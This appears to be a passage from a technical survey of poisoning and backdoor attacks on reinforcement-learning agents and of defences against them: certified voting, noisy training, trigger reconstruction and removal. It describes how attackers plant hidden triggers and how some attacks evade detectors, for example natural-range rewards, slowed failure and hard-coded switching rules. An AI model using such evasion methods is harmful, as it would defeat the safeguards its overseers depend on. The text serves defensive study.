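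Knowing something about the true rewards would help more. If the operator is certain that A is never worth less than 0.9, then $x$ is at least 0.15 and the robot should always take A. Banihashem and colleagues leave the use of such prior knowledge to future work. They tested the defence on problems with 4, 9 and 18 states. In the smallest, the target policy scored −0.42 under the true rewards, the defended policy 0.03 and the best policy 0.34. (The caption gives −0.42 as the score under the poisoned rewards, but the reported improvement makes sense only if it is the score under the true rewards.) Random noise added after the attack weakened the defence, because the method recognises suspicious actions by near-exact ties. Extending the method from these small problems to large neural networks remains an open problem.

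### When reward poisoning cannot succeed

In the setting Banihashem and colleagues study, the attacker always succeeds because the attacker can change any reward by any amount and the learner treats each state-action pair separately. Removing either condition can make a target policy unreachable.

Suppose first that poisoning can change each recorded reward by at most $c$. The value of any fixed policy then changes by at most $c/(1-\gamma)$, so a policy whose true value exceeds every other policy's by more than $2c/(1-\gamma)$ remains the best under the poisoned rewards. The corridor choice is a single decision, so the true gap only needs to exceed $2c$. With $c = 0.15$, the attacker can lower A's reward from 1 to 0.85 and raise B's from 0.6 to 0.75, but A's is still higher.

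However, the defender can apply the test only to the observed gap. That gap is 0.10, which is less than 0.30, so the defender can't be sure that A is better even though the attack failed. The test becomes very strict over longer tasks. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the observed gap has to be more than 20 times the largest possible change to a single reward.

The second case concerns learners that can represent only certain reward functions. Suppose a robot must choose between corridors 10, 20 and 30 metres long, and it models reward as a linear function of length. Its estimate for the 20-metre corridor will always lie between its estimates for the other two. An attacker who can change only rewards therefore cannot make the middle corridor the single best choice, however much they change them. The same holds in any one-step problem with a linear reward model if the target action's features are an average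 of the features of its alternatives. But the robot would also fail to choose the middle corridor if it really were the best.

### Voting among policies trained on separate data

A defender who can't limit the size of each change may still limit how many trajectories the attacker tampers with. COPA, Wu and colleagues' method, uses this limit to certify robustness to poisoning by keeping trajectories separate during training.

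1. Compute a hash of each trajectory and use it to assign the trajectory to one of $u$ subsets. For Atari games the hash is simply the sum of all pixel values. The assignment depends only on the trajectory itself, so poisoning one trajectory cannot move the others.
2. Train a separate policy on each subset with an ordinary offline algorithm.
3. In use, let every policy vote on the action and take the one with the most votes. A fixed rule settles ties.

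Adding or removing one trajectory affects only one subset, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 50 policies vote at the fork and A beats B by 31 to 19. An attacker who corrupts five policies and turns them all from A to B brings the vote to 26 against 24, and the robot still takes A. Corrupting six makes it 25 to 25, and the tie rule decides. The number of changes that a decision can tolerate is

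$$K = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and $t$ is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. Here $K$ is 5 or 6. COPA counts replacing a trajectory as two changes, because the new version may land in a different subset from the old one. A certificate of 5 therefore covers five added trajectories but only two replaced ones.

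The defender does not need to see the clean dataset. If up to five changes to the available data cannot alter the action chosen by the vote, and the attacker made no more than five changes, then the clean dataset gives the same action, because it is within five changes of the available data.

This action certificate covers one decision in one state. A bound on total return has to cover everything that might follow a changed decision. Suppose the robot passes three forks, whose votes tolerate 12, 5 and 2 changes. With three changes, an attacker can affect only the last fork, but a wrong turn there takes the robot to places it would not otherwise have visited, and the votes in those places matter too. COPA searches the tree of all runs that the attacker could cause and takes the lowest return. The search requires an environment without randomness and a fixed starting state. The tree also grows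 exponentially, so Wu and colleagues certified returns over only 400 steps of Freeway, a road-crossing game, and 75 steps of Breakout.

With 50 policies, the highest possible $K$ is 25, reached when the vote is unanimous. For policies trained with DQN, a standard form of Q-learning, the average $K$ was 16.8 in Freeway, 7.2 in a simulated highway-driving task and 2.1 in Breakout. In Freeway the right move is nearly always to go forward, whereas Breakout requires frequent changes of direction and the policies often disagree. Even 25 trajectories is a tiny share of the data, since the Freeway dataset has 121,892 and the Breakout dataset 209,049.

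Splitting the data also lowers performance. A single policy trained on all of it scored 12.0 in Freeway and 97.6 in Breakout, while the vote of 50 policies scored 11.0 and 60.3. The Breakout scores varied so much between runs that the size of that loss is uncertain. Wu and colleagues tried to make close votes more robust by adding up votes from the last few steps. In one small example, six policies split three to three on the current step, so a single change could reverse the result. Over the last seven steps the count was 36 to 6, and the result could withstand two changes. Adding up votes helped slightly in Freeway, but in the highway task, where conditions change quickly, doing so over four steps cut the score from 29.1 to 13.4.

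A supplier who contributed 1% of the Freeway data would have provided about 1,200 trajectories, far more than any of these certificates covers. With signed provenance records, the defender could assign trajectories to subsets by supplier instead of by content, so that each dishonest supplier corrupts only one policy, however much data they send. A vote of 31 to 19 would then tolerate five dishonest suppliers. Wu and colleagues did not test this. The method would fail if one attacker could register under many names, and policies trained on data from only a few suppliers might disagree more often.

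### Certificates from noisy training

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced separate subsets with noise. Their method uses differential privacy, a technique that people developed to stop a trained model from revealing anybody's individual record. The trainer adds random noise to each update of the network, so that no single record has much influence on the outcome. That also limits the influence of a poisoned record. If $M(D)$ is the policy that this random training produces from dataset $D$, the guarantee for any set of outcomes $S$ is

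$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\lambda} \Pr[M(\tilde{D}) \in S] + \delta$$

where $\tilde{D}$ is any dataset within the permitted number of changes, $\lambda$ grows with that number and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. Anything computed from the policy inherits the guarantee, including its return. If returns lie between 0 and $b$, and $J$ is the expected return, then

$$J(\text{poisoned}) \ge e^{-\lambda}\left(J(\text{clean}) - b\delta\right)$$

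With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a negligible $\delta$, the poisoned policy keeps at least 61% of the clean policy's return. The guarantee is still at least half that return for $\lambda$ up to 0.69. A defender who has only the suspect data can measure the return of their own policy, so the bound is useful to them in reverse, as a limit on how much better a policy trained on clean data could have been.

To certify individual actions, Liu and colleagues trained 50 noisy policies and used their votes to estimate how likely each action was. The further the most likely action is ahead of the next, the more poisoned data it can tolerate. The method doesn't need to search possible runs, so it works in environments with randomness, and its return bound also covers continuous actions such as motor torques. Its certificates hold with 99.9% confidence, whereas COPA's hold with certainty. The results below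 are for DQN policies, and the last column gives the average number of changed trajectories that each action can tolerate.

| Game and method | Return without poison | Trajectories tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway, no noise | 20.1 | none certified |
| Freeway, noise level 1 | 16.9 | 32.6 |
| Freeway, noise level 2 | 16.6 | 58.7 |
| Freeway, noise level 3 | 16.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway, COPA vote | 16.4 | 10.1 |
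| Breakout, no noise | 385.4 | none certified |
| Breakout, noise level 1 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Breakout, noise level 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Breakout, noise level 2 | 268.4 | 16.9 |
| Breakout, COPA vote | 325.7 | 6.6 |

In Freeway, noisy training tolerates nearly six times as many poisoned trajectories as voting does at similar returns, but in Breakout it tolerates only slightly more. In HalfCheetah, a continuous-control task with a simulated robot, the noise lowered the clean return from 96.5 to between 83.4 and 90.5.

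The abstract claims a much larger improvement, with at least half the return guaranteed when up to 7% of the data is poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA, a ratio of about 900. These percentages seem to refer to datasets of different sizes. Liu and colleagues used 976 Freeway trajectories, of which 7.17% is 70. The COPA figure cannot refer to the same dataset, because 0.008% of 976 is less than a tenth of a trajectory. For COPA's own 121,892 trajectories, 0.008% is about 10. Tolerating 70 poisoned trajectories instead of 10 is still a clear improvement, and the new bound covers expected return over whole games, while COPA's covers one short run.

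The kind of tampering also matters. Against an attacker who edits individual transitions after collection, the Freeway policies at noise level 2 tolerated an average of 145.5 edits per action, or about 0.007% of the 2 million transitions in the dataset.

### How the loss grows with the corrupted share

Another group of methods aims for a policy whose expected return is close to the best possible, rather than trying to keep individual actions unchanged. Analyses of these methods examine how the shortfall in return depends on the corrupted fraction $\alpha$.

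Part of the shortfall is unavoidable. Suppose corridor A always pays 0.60, and corridor B pays 1 on some trips and nothing on the rest. In one building B pays on 60.5% of trips and in another on 59.5%. An attacker who controls 1% of trips can make the first building look exactly like the second. The robot sees the same records in both, and whichever corridor it settles on, it loses 0.005 per trip in one of the buildings. More data does not help, because the attacker's 1% grows with it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, proved the general version for online learners. For any algorithm there is an environment in which, with probability at least 1/4, it ends up no better than

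$$\frac{\alpha}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

below the best policy. Their attacker watches the training and may replace any reward or next state, as long as they do so in no more than a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes.

For algorithms that a defender could run, the known guarantees are weaker. Policy-gradient methods adjust a network in small steps that seem to increase its return. Zhang and colleagues showed that one of them, natural policy gradient, has some resistance to poisoning even without modification. If poisoned rewards stay between 0 and 1, its shortfall grows no faster than $\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the corrupted fraction of the data. For rewards of unlimited size, they added a filter that repeatedly fits the learner's value estimates, finds the direction in which individual records' effects on the fit differ most, and drops the extreme records. With the filter, the shortfall grows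 no faster than $\alpha^{1/4}$. To halve these bounds, the corrupted fraction has to fall to a quarter of its value in the first case and a sixteenth in the second.

Neither algorithm needs to know $\alpha$, but both assume that training episodes start from a varied set of states that includes those the best policy would visit. Without such starts, the researchers' bound for an exploring algorithm grows with $\alpha^{1/7}$, so halving the bound would require 128 times less corruption.

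They tested the filter on six simulated robots, with 1% of episodes corrupted by an attack that reversed the rewards and multiplied them by up to 64. An unprotected policy-gradient method failed completely, while the filtered one did about as well as the unprotected one did on clean data. In a separate demonstration with a multiplier of 100, the HalfCheetah robot learned to run backwards without the filter and forwards with it. This attack was crude, however. On the hardest robot, the filter detected less of the poison when the multiplier was small, although the unprotected method could also cope at those levels. A backdoor attacker would aim for this kind of subtle influence, because they do not need to lower the average return.

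Offline learners are in a worse position. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved that these learners cannot avoid a loss of order $dH\alpha$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $d$ is the number of features that describe a state and action. In a small problem with no generalisation between states, $d$ is the number of state-action pairs.

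The factor $d$ appears because an attacker can concentrate on a single state-action pair. Suppose 10,000 records cover 100 pairs. At least one pair has 100 records or fewer, however the defender spreads them. An attacker who controls 0.5% of the data has 50 records, enough to rewrite half of that pair's data and move its average reward by up to 0.5. With 1%, the attacker can rewrite all of it. If the learner were estimating only one average from all 10,000 records, 50 corrupted records could move it by only 0.005.

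Zhang and colleagues also gave an algorithm, a robust form of value iteration. It divides the records into one group per time step and works backwards from the last step, estimating the value of each action from its immediate reward and the estimated value of the next state. The estimates come from a regression method that resists corrupted points. If the data cover every direction in the feature space, the shortfall is at most a constant times

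$$\sqrt{\frac{(\sigma + H)^2 H^3\, \mathrm{poly}(d)}{\xi^2 N}} + \frac{(\sigma + H) H^2}{\xi}\,\alpha$$

Here $N$ is the number of records, $\sigma$ is the noise in the rewards, $\mathrm{poly}(d)$ is a polynomial in $d$, and $\xi$ measures how well the data cover the least-covered direction. The first term shrinks towards zero with more data, but the second does not. Since $\xi$ can be at most $1/d$, the second term is of order $H^3 d\alpha$ at best, while the lower bound is of order $Hd\alpha$. If $H = 10$, $d = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.1\%$, and constants are ignored, the unavoidable loss is 1 out of a maximum return of 10. The guarantee allows a loss of 100, ten times the maximum return, so it is uninformative. The result helps in understanding how loss depends on corruption, but it would rarely give a defender a usable number.

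When the data leave parts of the environment uncovered, the learner subtracts a penalty from the value of poorly covered actions. Setting this penalty requires knowing $\alpha$, and Zhang and colleagues proved that no offline algorithm can adapt to an unknown $\alpha$ in this case. Ye and Yang (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, extended the theory beyond linear models by weighting records according to the learner's uncertainty about them. They measure the total amount of corruption, $\zeta$, instead of the number of corrupted records. For linear models, their method's extra loss from corruption is of order $\zeta d/n$ over $n$ episodes, which matches the known lower bound, but the method also requires knowing $\zeta$ in advance.

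### Recovering after an attack

A defender who trained with a partitioned vote and later discovers the attack can delete the bad supplier's trajectories and retrain only the policies whose subsets contained them. With 50 policies, five bad trajectories affect at most five. Unless the defender assigned subsets by supplier, a supplier with thousands of trajectories will have contributed to all 50 subsets, and every policy will need retraining.

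Poisoned dynamics are harder to notice from experience. Suppose a tampered simulator blocks corridor A on half of all trips, so that A seems to yield an average reward of 0.5. The robot learns to take corridor B, which yields a reward of 0.6 in the real building, as expected. It doesn't discover that the simulator was wrong about A because it never tries A. Five deliberate trips through A would probably be enough to reveal the error, since five clear runs in a row would have only about a 3% chance of happening if the simulator were right. In a larger environment, the robot has to retry every action that the attack taught it to avoid, which is the same need for varied starting states that appears in the policy-gradient guarantees.

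Adding clean data without removing the poisoned data helps only gradually. Doubling the dataset with clean records halves $\alpha$ and the part of the offline bound that does not otherwise shrink. Retraining on clean experience can also restore ordinary performance while leaving a backdoor in place, as it did in the moderately retrained world models of Riaño and colleagues.

### Which guarantees reach a hidden trigger

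Most of these guarantees concern return in a clean environment. A backdoor policy loses no return there, so it can satisfy them. This applies to the worst-case reward defence, the corruption-robust bounds and COPA's return bound. The search behind COPA's bound starts in a clean environment and never reaches a state with the trigger.

A defender can, however, compute an action certificate for whatever state the agent is in. Suppose an attacker adds three trajectories that teach the robot to take B when it sees the marker. At most three of the 50 policies learn this and vote for B when the marker appears. The other 47 vote as they would have after clean training. If the count is 40 to 10 for A, the certificate tolerates at least 14 changes, so the backdoor fails. The defender doesn't have to know that the marker is a trigger, or even notice it. The computation is also fast enough for many uses.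 Even COPA's most elaborate voting rule took about 79 seconds for a Freeway episode of up to 1,000 steps.

The defender has to compute the certificate while the agent runs, because nobody knows beforehand which states to check. All the published averages come from ordinary play. The 47 unpoisoned policies may choose different actions in response to a marker that was absent from their training data, which would make the vote too close to certify. In that case the defender needs a fallback, such as stopping the robot. A certificate shows only that clean training would have led to the same action, which could still be a bad one.

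The certificates also cover only small attacks. The offline backdoor of Zhao and colleagues altered up to 5% of transitions. Even if an attacker packed those into as few trajectories as possible, they would fill about 5% of the trajectories, or roughly 6,100 in COPA's Freeway dataset, where no certificate exceeds 25. In the smaller datasets of Liu and colleagues, 5% is 49 trajectories for Freeway and 182 for Breakout. The Freeway figure is below the DQN policies' average certificate of 58.7 at noise level 2, but the Breakout figure is well above their highest average of 16.9.

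Liu and colleagues' return bound could in principle cover a trigger too, because it holds in any environment that the defender fixes in advance, including one where the marker appears. But the bound is a fraction of the return that a clean-trained policy would get in that environment, and a defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure that return. The defender would have to assume that a clean-trained policy ignores the marker.

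| Method | Assumed limit on the attacker | Guarantee | Covers a trigger absent from clean data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rewards (Banihashem and colleagues) | Cheapest possible change, with a margin below a known ceiling | True return at least equal to return under the observed rewards | No |
| Voting, one action (Wu and colleagues) | Number of changed trajectories | Same action as after clean training | Yes, if the defender computes it in the triggered state and the vote is decisive |
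| Voting, total return (Wu and colleagues) | The same, in an environment without randomness | Lowest return over every run the attacker could cause | No, unless the search includes the trigger |
| Noisy training, one action (Liu and colleagues) | Number of changed trajectories or transitions | Same action as after clean training, with 99.9% confidence | Yes, on the same conditions as voting |
| Noisy training, expected return (Liu and colleagues) | The same | A fraction of the return after clean training | Only if the defender knows how a clean-trained policy does with the trigger present |
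| Corruption-robust learning (Zhang and colleagues, online; Zhang and colleagues, offline) | Fraction of corrupted episodes or records | A limit on the loss of expected return | No |

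## Searching a finished policy for hidden triggers and removing them

A company that buys a finished policy usually has no training data to screen or divide, and ordinary runs in a clean environment will not expose a backdoor. The company can instead search for the trigger, a change to the agent's input that makes its return collapse. Researchers call this trigger reconstruction.

For a trigger that the attacker adds to the agent's observations, the search is an optimisation problem:

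$$\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{D}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right] \quad \text{with } a_t = \pi(s_t + \delta)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change and $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of changes the defender will consider. If the trigger is a sequence of moves by an opponent, the defender searches over those moves instead. The set has to exclude large changes, because any policy fails if its input changes enough. Covering the delivery robot's camera would make it miss its corridor even if nobody had tampered with its policy, but a small floor marker that sends it down corridor B is much more suspicious.

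There are too many possible triggers to try them all. A 3-by-3-pixel patch with 256 grey levels has about $5 \times 10^{21}$ patterns, before counting the places on the screen where it could go. A search therefore needs some indication that one guess is closer to the trigger than another, and search methods differ mainly in where they get it.

### Reconstructing triggers in observations

*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) bases its search for triggers on the way attackers usually plant a backdoor. In the attacks it studies, the attacker gives the agent a very high false reward for taking a chosen action when the trigger is visible. Many agents also learn a value network during training, which estimates the return to expect from a state or action. If the network was trained on false rewards, it predicts a high return whenever the trigger appears. The defender can therefore look for a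 small change to the agent's input that raises the predicted return, then run the policy with that change to see whether the true return falls.

Suppose the attacker paid the delivery robot a false reward of 5.0 for taking B when it saw the marker. Its value network predicts 1.0 at an ordinary fork and 5.0 at a fork with the marker, but the robot really earns 0.6 there. In general the search is for

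$$\max_{\Delta} \; \sum_{s} \rho^{\pi}(s)\, Q_{\pi}\big(s + \Delta,\; \pi(s + \Delta)\big)$$

where $\rho^{\pi}(s)$ is how often the policy visits state $s$. Two penalties favour changes that are small and smooth, because earlier attackers used compact patches. The algorithm draws candidate changes from a probability distribution, scores them with the value network and shifts the distribution towards those that scored well. It doesn't follow the value network's own gradients, which could produce an image that fools the value network without affecting the agent's actions.

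The defender then adds the best candidate to every observation in the clean environment and computes

$$\phi = \frac{\text{average reward with the change} - \text{average reward without it}}{\text{largest reward difference possible in the environment}}$$

A score near −1 means that the change destroys the policy's performance. For an untampered policy, the search should find a change that either helps or has little effect, so the score should be zero or above. Chen and colleagues set BIRD to flag a policy when $\phi$ was −0.9 or lower. This strict threshold avoids false alarms, but it could miss a backdoor that does moderate harm. For example, if the delivery robot can also crash and earn nothing, the largest possible difference is 1.0 and the marker's score is only −0.4.

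BIRD's main tests covered nine scenarios: four Atari games, two kinds of team policy in StarCraft, and three contests between simulated robots. Each scenario had five backdoored and five clean policies. BIRD made no mistakes on one of the StarCraft teams, and its F1 score of 0.909 in the game Q\*bert corresponds to a single false alarm. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, where one robot tries to block another, its F1 score was 0.667, the same as a defender would get by flagging all ten policies. The samples are small, but BIRD clearly did better than two detectors borrowed from image classification.

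BIRD needs the policy's weights and a genuine copy of its value network. A supplier could leave the value network out or substitute a harmless one, and Chen and colleagues discuss both as harder settings for BIRD. The method also seems to depend on the false rewards being unusually high. Adversarial inception, the attack by Rathbun and colleagues, keeps rewards within their natural limits. In the corridor version, the recorded reward for taking B at the marker is 1.0. The value network would then predict 1.0 with or without the marker, so the search would have no increase in predicted value to follow.

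### Searching an opponent's moves

*PolicyCleanse*, also from 2023, does not need the value network. The defender only has to run the suspect agent in its environment and observe its rewards. They then train a second agent to play against it, rewarding the second agent whenever the suspect agent loses reward. If the suspect agent has a backdoor, the opponent may learn moves that trigger it.

The researchers found that a triggered agent takes a while to fail, so in each attempt the opponent acts for 10 steps against a humanoid robot, or 40 against a four-legged "ant", and then stays still for 50 steps while the defender adds up the suspect agent's rewards. A humanoid that falls over counts as a detection. For ants, the defender looks for a total more than about four standard deviations worse than usual, using a measure of standard deviation that extreme values don't distort.

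Whether a trigger works can depend on the starting position, so the defender repeats the search from many random starts. In the least favourable cases, 11.6% of starts led to a trigger for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. At 11.6%, a defender would need about 38 independent starts for a 99% chance of finding a trigger. With enough starts, the method correctly classified all 50 backdoored and all 50 clean policies tested for each game.

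The search often found moves that looked different from the attacker's own trigger yet caused the same failure. A network that learns a trigger from examples evidently responds to a range of similar inputs. This makes the search easier, because the defender only needs to find an input close enough to the trigger.

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained opponent with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method common in game-playing programs. The defender needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state and try a different continuation, but doesn't need the policy's weights.

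1. At a given state, choose a move for the opponent. Some of the time, choose at random from all possible moves. Otherwise, choose from the region that lies closer to the best move so far than to any other move already tried.
2. Let the suspect policy respond, and run the simulator forward for a set number of steps.
3. Score the result by the reward that the suspect policy lost, and use it to update the scores of the moves that led there.
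4. When the budget runs out, replay the best sequences to check that they reliably cause a failure.

The update in step 3 is

$$\hat{Q}(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow -R_t + \gamma \max_{a} \hat{Q}(s_{t+1}, a)$$

where $R_t$ is the suspect policy's reward and $a$ ranges over the opponent's next moves tried so far. The maximum matters because a trigger may lie on only one branch. If one continuation out of ten costs the policy 0.4 and the rest cost nothing, an average would give the earlier move a score of 0.04, while the maximum gives it 0.4 and directs the search back to it.

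Chen and colleagues compared Plan2Cleanse with PolicyCleanse and with random moves in two contests between simulated robots, and in a mobile-phone network where a malicious phone sends the trigger to the network's controller. They also varied how readily the controller responded to its trigger. The table gives the share of random starts from which each method found a trigger within 1,000 episodes.

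| Setting | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Phone network, responsive backdoor | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
| Phone network, moderately responsive | 2.0% | 48.4% | 90.6% |
| Phone network, rarely responsive | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

None of the searches on untampered policies found a trigger. PolicyCleanse compared worst on the ant, where random moves found triggers about as often. The PolicyCleanse paper had not tried random search on backdoored agents, so it could not show how much the trained opponent contributed. The humanoid comparison is somewhat more favourable, since PolicyCleanse reached about 80% in its own paper with 3,000 episodes. Even so, tree search needed far less interaction, averaging 46 environment steps per humanoid trigger compared with 765 for PolicyCleanse.

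The last row also shows the limits of the newer method, which missed the rarely responsive backdoor in more than a quarter of searches. The less often a trigger works, the fewer useful scores the search receives. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Plan2Cleanse cannot guarantee finding a rare trigger, and they suggest repeating the search with different random seeds.

### Locating triggers in recorded episodes

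SHINE, which Yuan, Guo and colleagues presented in 2024, applies an explanation method to recordings of the agent to find which parts of an episode best account for its outcome. It treats these parts as the likely trigger and retrains the policy to ignore them. In the corridor example, it would pick out the marker because the low-reward trips have it in common. The marker must appear in some of the recordings, so a defender who has only run the policy in a clean environment cannot find the trigger this way.

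Later papers report mixed results for SHINE. In the *Plan2Cleanse* paper, Chen and colleagues report that they could not reproduce its published results on Atari games, despite using the official code and exchanging emails with SHINE's first author. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026), which is mainly about a monitor for agents in use, reports that SHINE separated triggered steps from normal ones with an average AUROC of 0.819 for observation triggers and 0.796 for triggers based on opponents' moves. Both results could be right, because flagging triggered steps is easier than repairing the policy. The two papers also disagree on what SHINE requires. *Plan2Cleanse* lists it as needing no clean data, while *PolicyGuard* includes it among the defences that assume a clean environment.

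Plan2Cleanse, too, needs recordings that contain the trigger when the trigger is a patch on an Atari screen. It divides each frame into 49 squares, paints over them one at a time and checks whether the policy's action changes. If only one square changes the action, that square gets a vote. In 1,000 frames, about a tenth of which contained the trigger, 60 of 64 votes went to the correct square for a checkerboard patch, and 14 of 15 for a plain one. An untampered policy produced 18 votes, nine of them for a single square. Chen and colleagues dismiss those nine partly because they amount to less than 1% of the frames, but the correct square for the plain patch got votes in only 1.4%. The share of votes going to the top square separates tampered from untampered policies better, though 15 and 18 votes are very few to base a decision on.

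### Attackers who know the defence

PolicyCleanse tests an attack designed to evade its own method. The method looks for a rapid loss of reward, so the attack slowed the triggered agent's failure until 5,000 rounds of search no longer detected the attack. It escaped detection in all four games, but it lost more than 19.6% of its effect in each, and in three of them the triggered agent failed hardly more often than an untampered one. The triggered agents also took 14% to 59% longer to fail, which would give a human operator more time to step in.

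These figures come from one agent per game and from an attacker who wanted the agent to lose quickly. An attacker with a different aim might reduce the agent's reward very little. The delivery robot's backdoor lowers its reward by 0.4 per triggered trip and never makes it fall over, so a defender looking for falls wouldn't notice the backdoor even if the search came across the marker.

Chen and colleagues tried two attacks on BIRD. In the first, the trigger changed shape and position from one state to the next, but the backdoor hardly worked, lowering the Space Invaders score only from 580 to 510, so the attack barely tested BIRD. The second attack targeted the removal stage by keeping the network's weights small so that no neurons would stand out. BIRD still raised the score with the trigger present from 170 to 512, compared with 563 without the trigger.

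Guo and Huang tested a hard-coded backdoor, which is harder to search for. They left the original policy unchanged and attached a second policy designed to fail, along with a rule that switches to it when the trigger appears. The table gives the average AUROC for telling triggered steps from normal ones. Neural Cleanse is the trigger-reconstruction method from image classification that Kiourti and colleagues also tried.

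| Method | Learned backdoor | Hard-coded backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse (black-box version for the hard-coded case), observation triggers | 0.714 | 0.500 |
| PolicyCleanse, opponents' moves | 0.718 | 0.503 |
| SHINE, observation triggers | 0.819 | 0.826 |
| SHINE, opponents' moves | 0.796 | 0.810 |

Both search methods fell to chance-level performance. The poor result for PolicyCleanse comes from one of its inventors, Junfeng Guo, who is the first author of both the PolicyCleanse and PolicyGuard papers.

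A hard-coded rule is harder to find by search than a learned backdoor because it does not respond to near misses. Suppose a robot earns 0.6 for taking corridor B and 1.0 otherwise. With a learned backdoor, it takes corridor B 2% of the time when it sees a smudge on the floor, 30% when it sees half the marker, and 99% when it sees all of it. Its average reward is then 0.992, 0.88 and 0.604. A search can move from the smudge to the half marker to the full marker because the reward falls at every step. With a hard-coded rule, the robot earns 1.0, 1.0 and 0.6, so the first two guesses look no better than a blank floor.

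Gradients fail for the same reason. A gradient measures how the output changes when the input changes slightly, and if an exact rule checks for the trigger, the trigger has no effect on that change for almost every input. Without either signal, the defender can only guess. The ant robot has eight joint commands at each step. If a trigger requires every command to fall within a particular tenth of its range for five steps in a row, one random sequence in $10^{40}$ will set it off.

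Guo and Huang did not test BIRD or Plan2Cleanse. Tree search also relies on falling rewards for guidance, so it would probably do no better against an exact trigger. SHINE avoids this difficulty because it doesn't have to produce the trigger; it received complete episodes in which the triggered behaviour had already happened. PolicyCleanse was also designed to judge whole policies, whereas Guo and Huang scored individual steps. That may explain its modest 0.718 on learned backdoors, but not the drop to 0.503.

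A hard-coded backdoor of this simple kind requires program code alongside the network, so a user who accepts only weights in a standard format can exclude it, just as they could exclude the malicious opponent of Liu and colleagues. This defence isn't available to a customer who can only query somebody else's system. There are also theorems about backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

### Loss sharpness as an indicator

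A defender who has a policy's weights can look for signs of a backdoor without knowing the trigger. *Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary training with four backdoor attacks on nine control tasks. It measured the sharpness of the loss landscape, which is how much a network's training error rises when its weights change slightly. The attacks increased the range of sharpness, the gap between its highest and lowest values, by 635%. The range of weight sizes rose by 99%, and the range of a measure of variety in the network's internal representations rose by 19%.

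The sharpness was abnormal whether the attacker planted the backdoor during the original training or added it to a finished policy. This is useful because records of the training data won't reveal changes an attacker makes to a policy's weights after training.

Ma and colleagues present sharpness as a promising basis for detecting backdoors. To use it as a test, a defender would need a sharpness threshold for judging a single policy, and a wider range across training does not provide one. They would also need to know how the developer trained the policy. Some developers use sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours flat regions of the loss landscape. Of the seven training techniques in the study, it was the only one that made backdoors more effective. In robotic tasks where the attacker added the backdoor after training, it raised the attack success rate from 17.8% to 32.6%. A policy trained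 this way might have a strong backdoor and low sharpness, though the study's main figures on sharpness do not establish whether this happens.

### Removing a backdoor or training again

The easiest way to try to remove a backdoor is fine-tuning, which means training the supplied policy for a while longer in the clean environment. This rarely affects the backdoor, because the trigger never appears in that environment and the agent never loses reward for responding to it. Chen and colleagues compared fine-tuning with BIRD's removal method by measuring average scores in two Atari games and win rates in You-Shall-Not-Pass, both without the attacker's real trigger and with it present in every state.

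| Policy | Breakout, without / with trigger | Q\*bert, without / with trigger | You-Shall-Not-Pass, without / with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| As supplied | 298 / 8 | 13,488 / 150 | 52.8% / 16.5% |
| Fine-tuned in the clean environment | 317 / 11 | 13,151 / 173 | 53.5% / 18.4% |
| After BIRD | 320 / 269 | 13,389 / 12,694 | 48.2% / 46.7% |

In BIRD's removal method, the defender feeds the reconstructed trigger to the policy, finds the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly, and resets them to zero. The defender then retrains the whole network using the true rewards, with the reconstructed trigger present on some steps. A constraint keeps the policy's behaviour on clean observations close to what it was before.

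The reset is essential because retraining without it taught the policy to ignore only the reconstructed trigger. The policy still responded to the real one, scoring zero in Q\*bert and winning only 29.5% of You-Shall-Not-Pass games. Chen and colleagues found that the two triggers activate many of the same neurons despite looking different, so BIRD can weaken the response to the real trigger by resetting the neurons that respond to the reconstructed one.

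In PolicyCleanse, the defender takes the episodes in which the agent failed, replaces each bad action with one that earns a higher return, and trains the agent to copy a mixture of these corrected episodes and normal ones. This is a form of unlearning, or training a network to lose a particular response. The method beat an earlier fine-tuning defence by at least 3% in win rate across the games. PolicyCleanse also reports that the earlier defence worked fairly well in You-Shall-Not-Pass and the ant game, where the BIRD experiments found almost no benefit from fine-tuning. The two papers may have used different fine-tuning procedures, and either result may fail to carry over to another policy.

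Plan2Cleanse leaves the network unchanged. It stores the dangerous moves its search found and checks for them while the agent runs. When the opponent makes one, the program simulates several alternatives to the policy's chosen action and takes the one with the highest predicted return. At a fork with the marker, it would simulate a trip down each corridor and send the robot down A.

With the trigger in use, this raised the humanoid's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% for PolicyCleanse and 47.0% for an untampered agent. Looking ahead in a simulator would probably help any agent, so some of the gain may not come from countering the backdoor. A comparison with an untampered agent using the same planner would have been fairer. For the ant, PolicyCleanse did better, at 40.3% against 31.3%. The phone network recovered nearly all of its speed.

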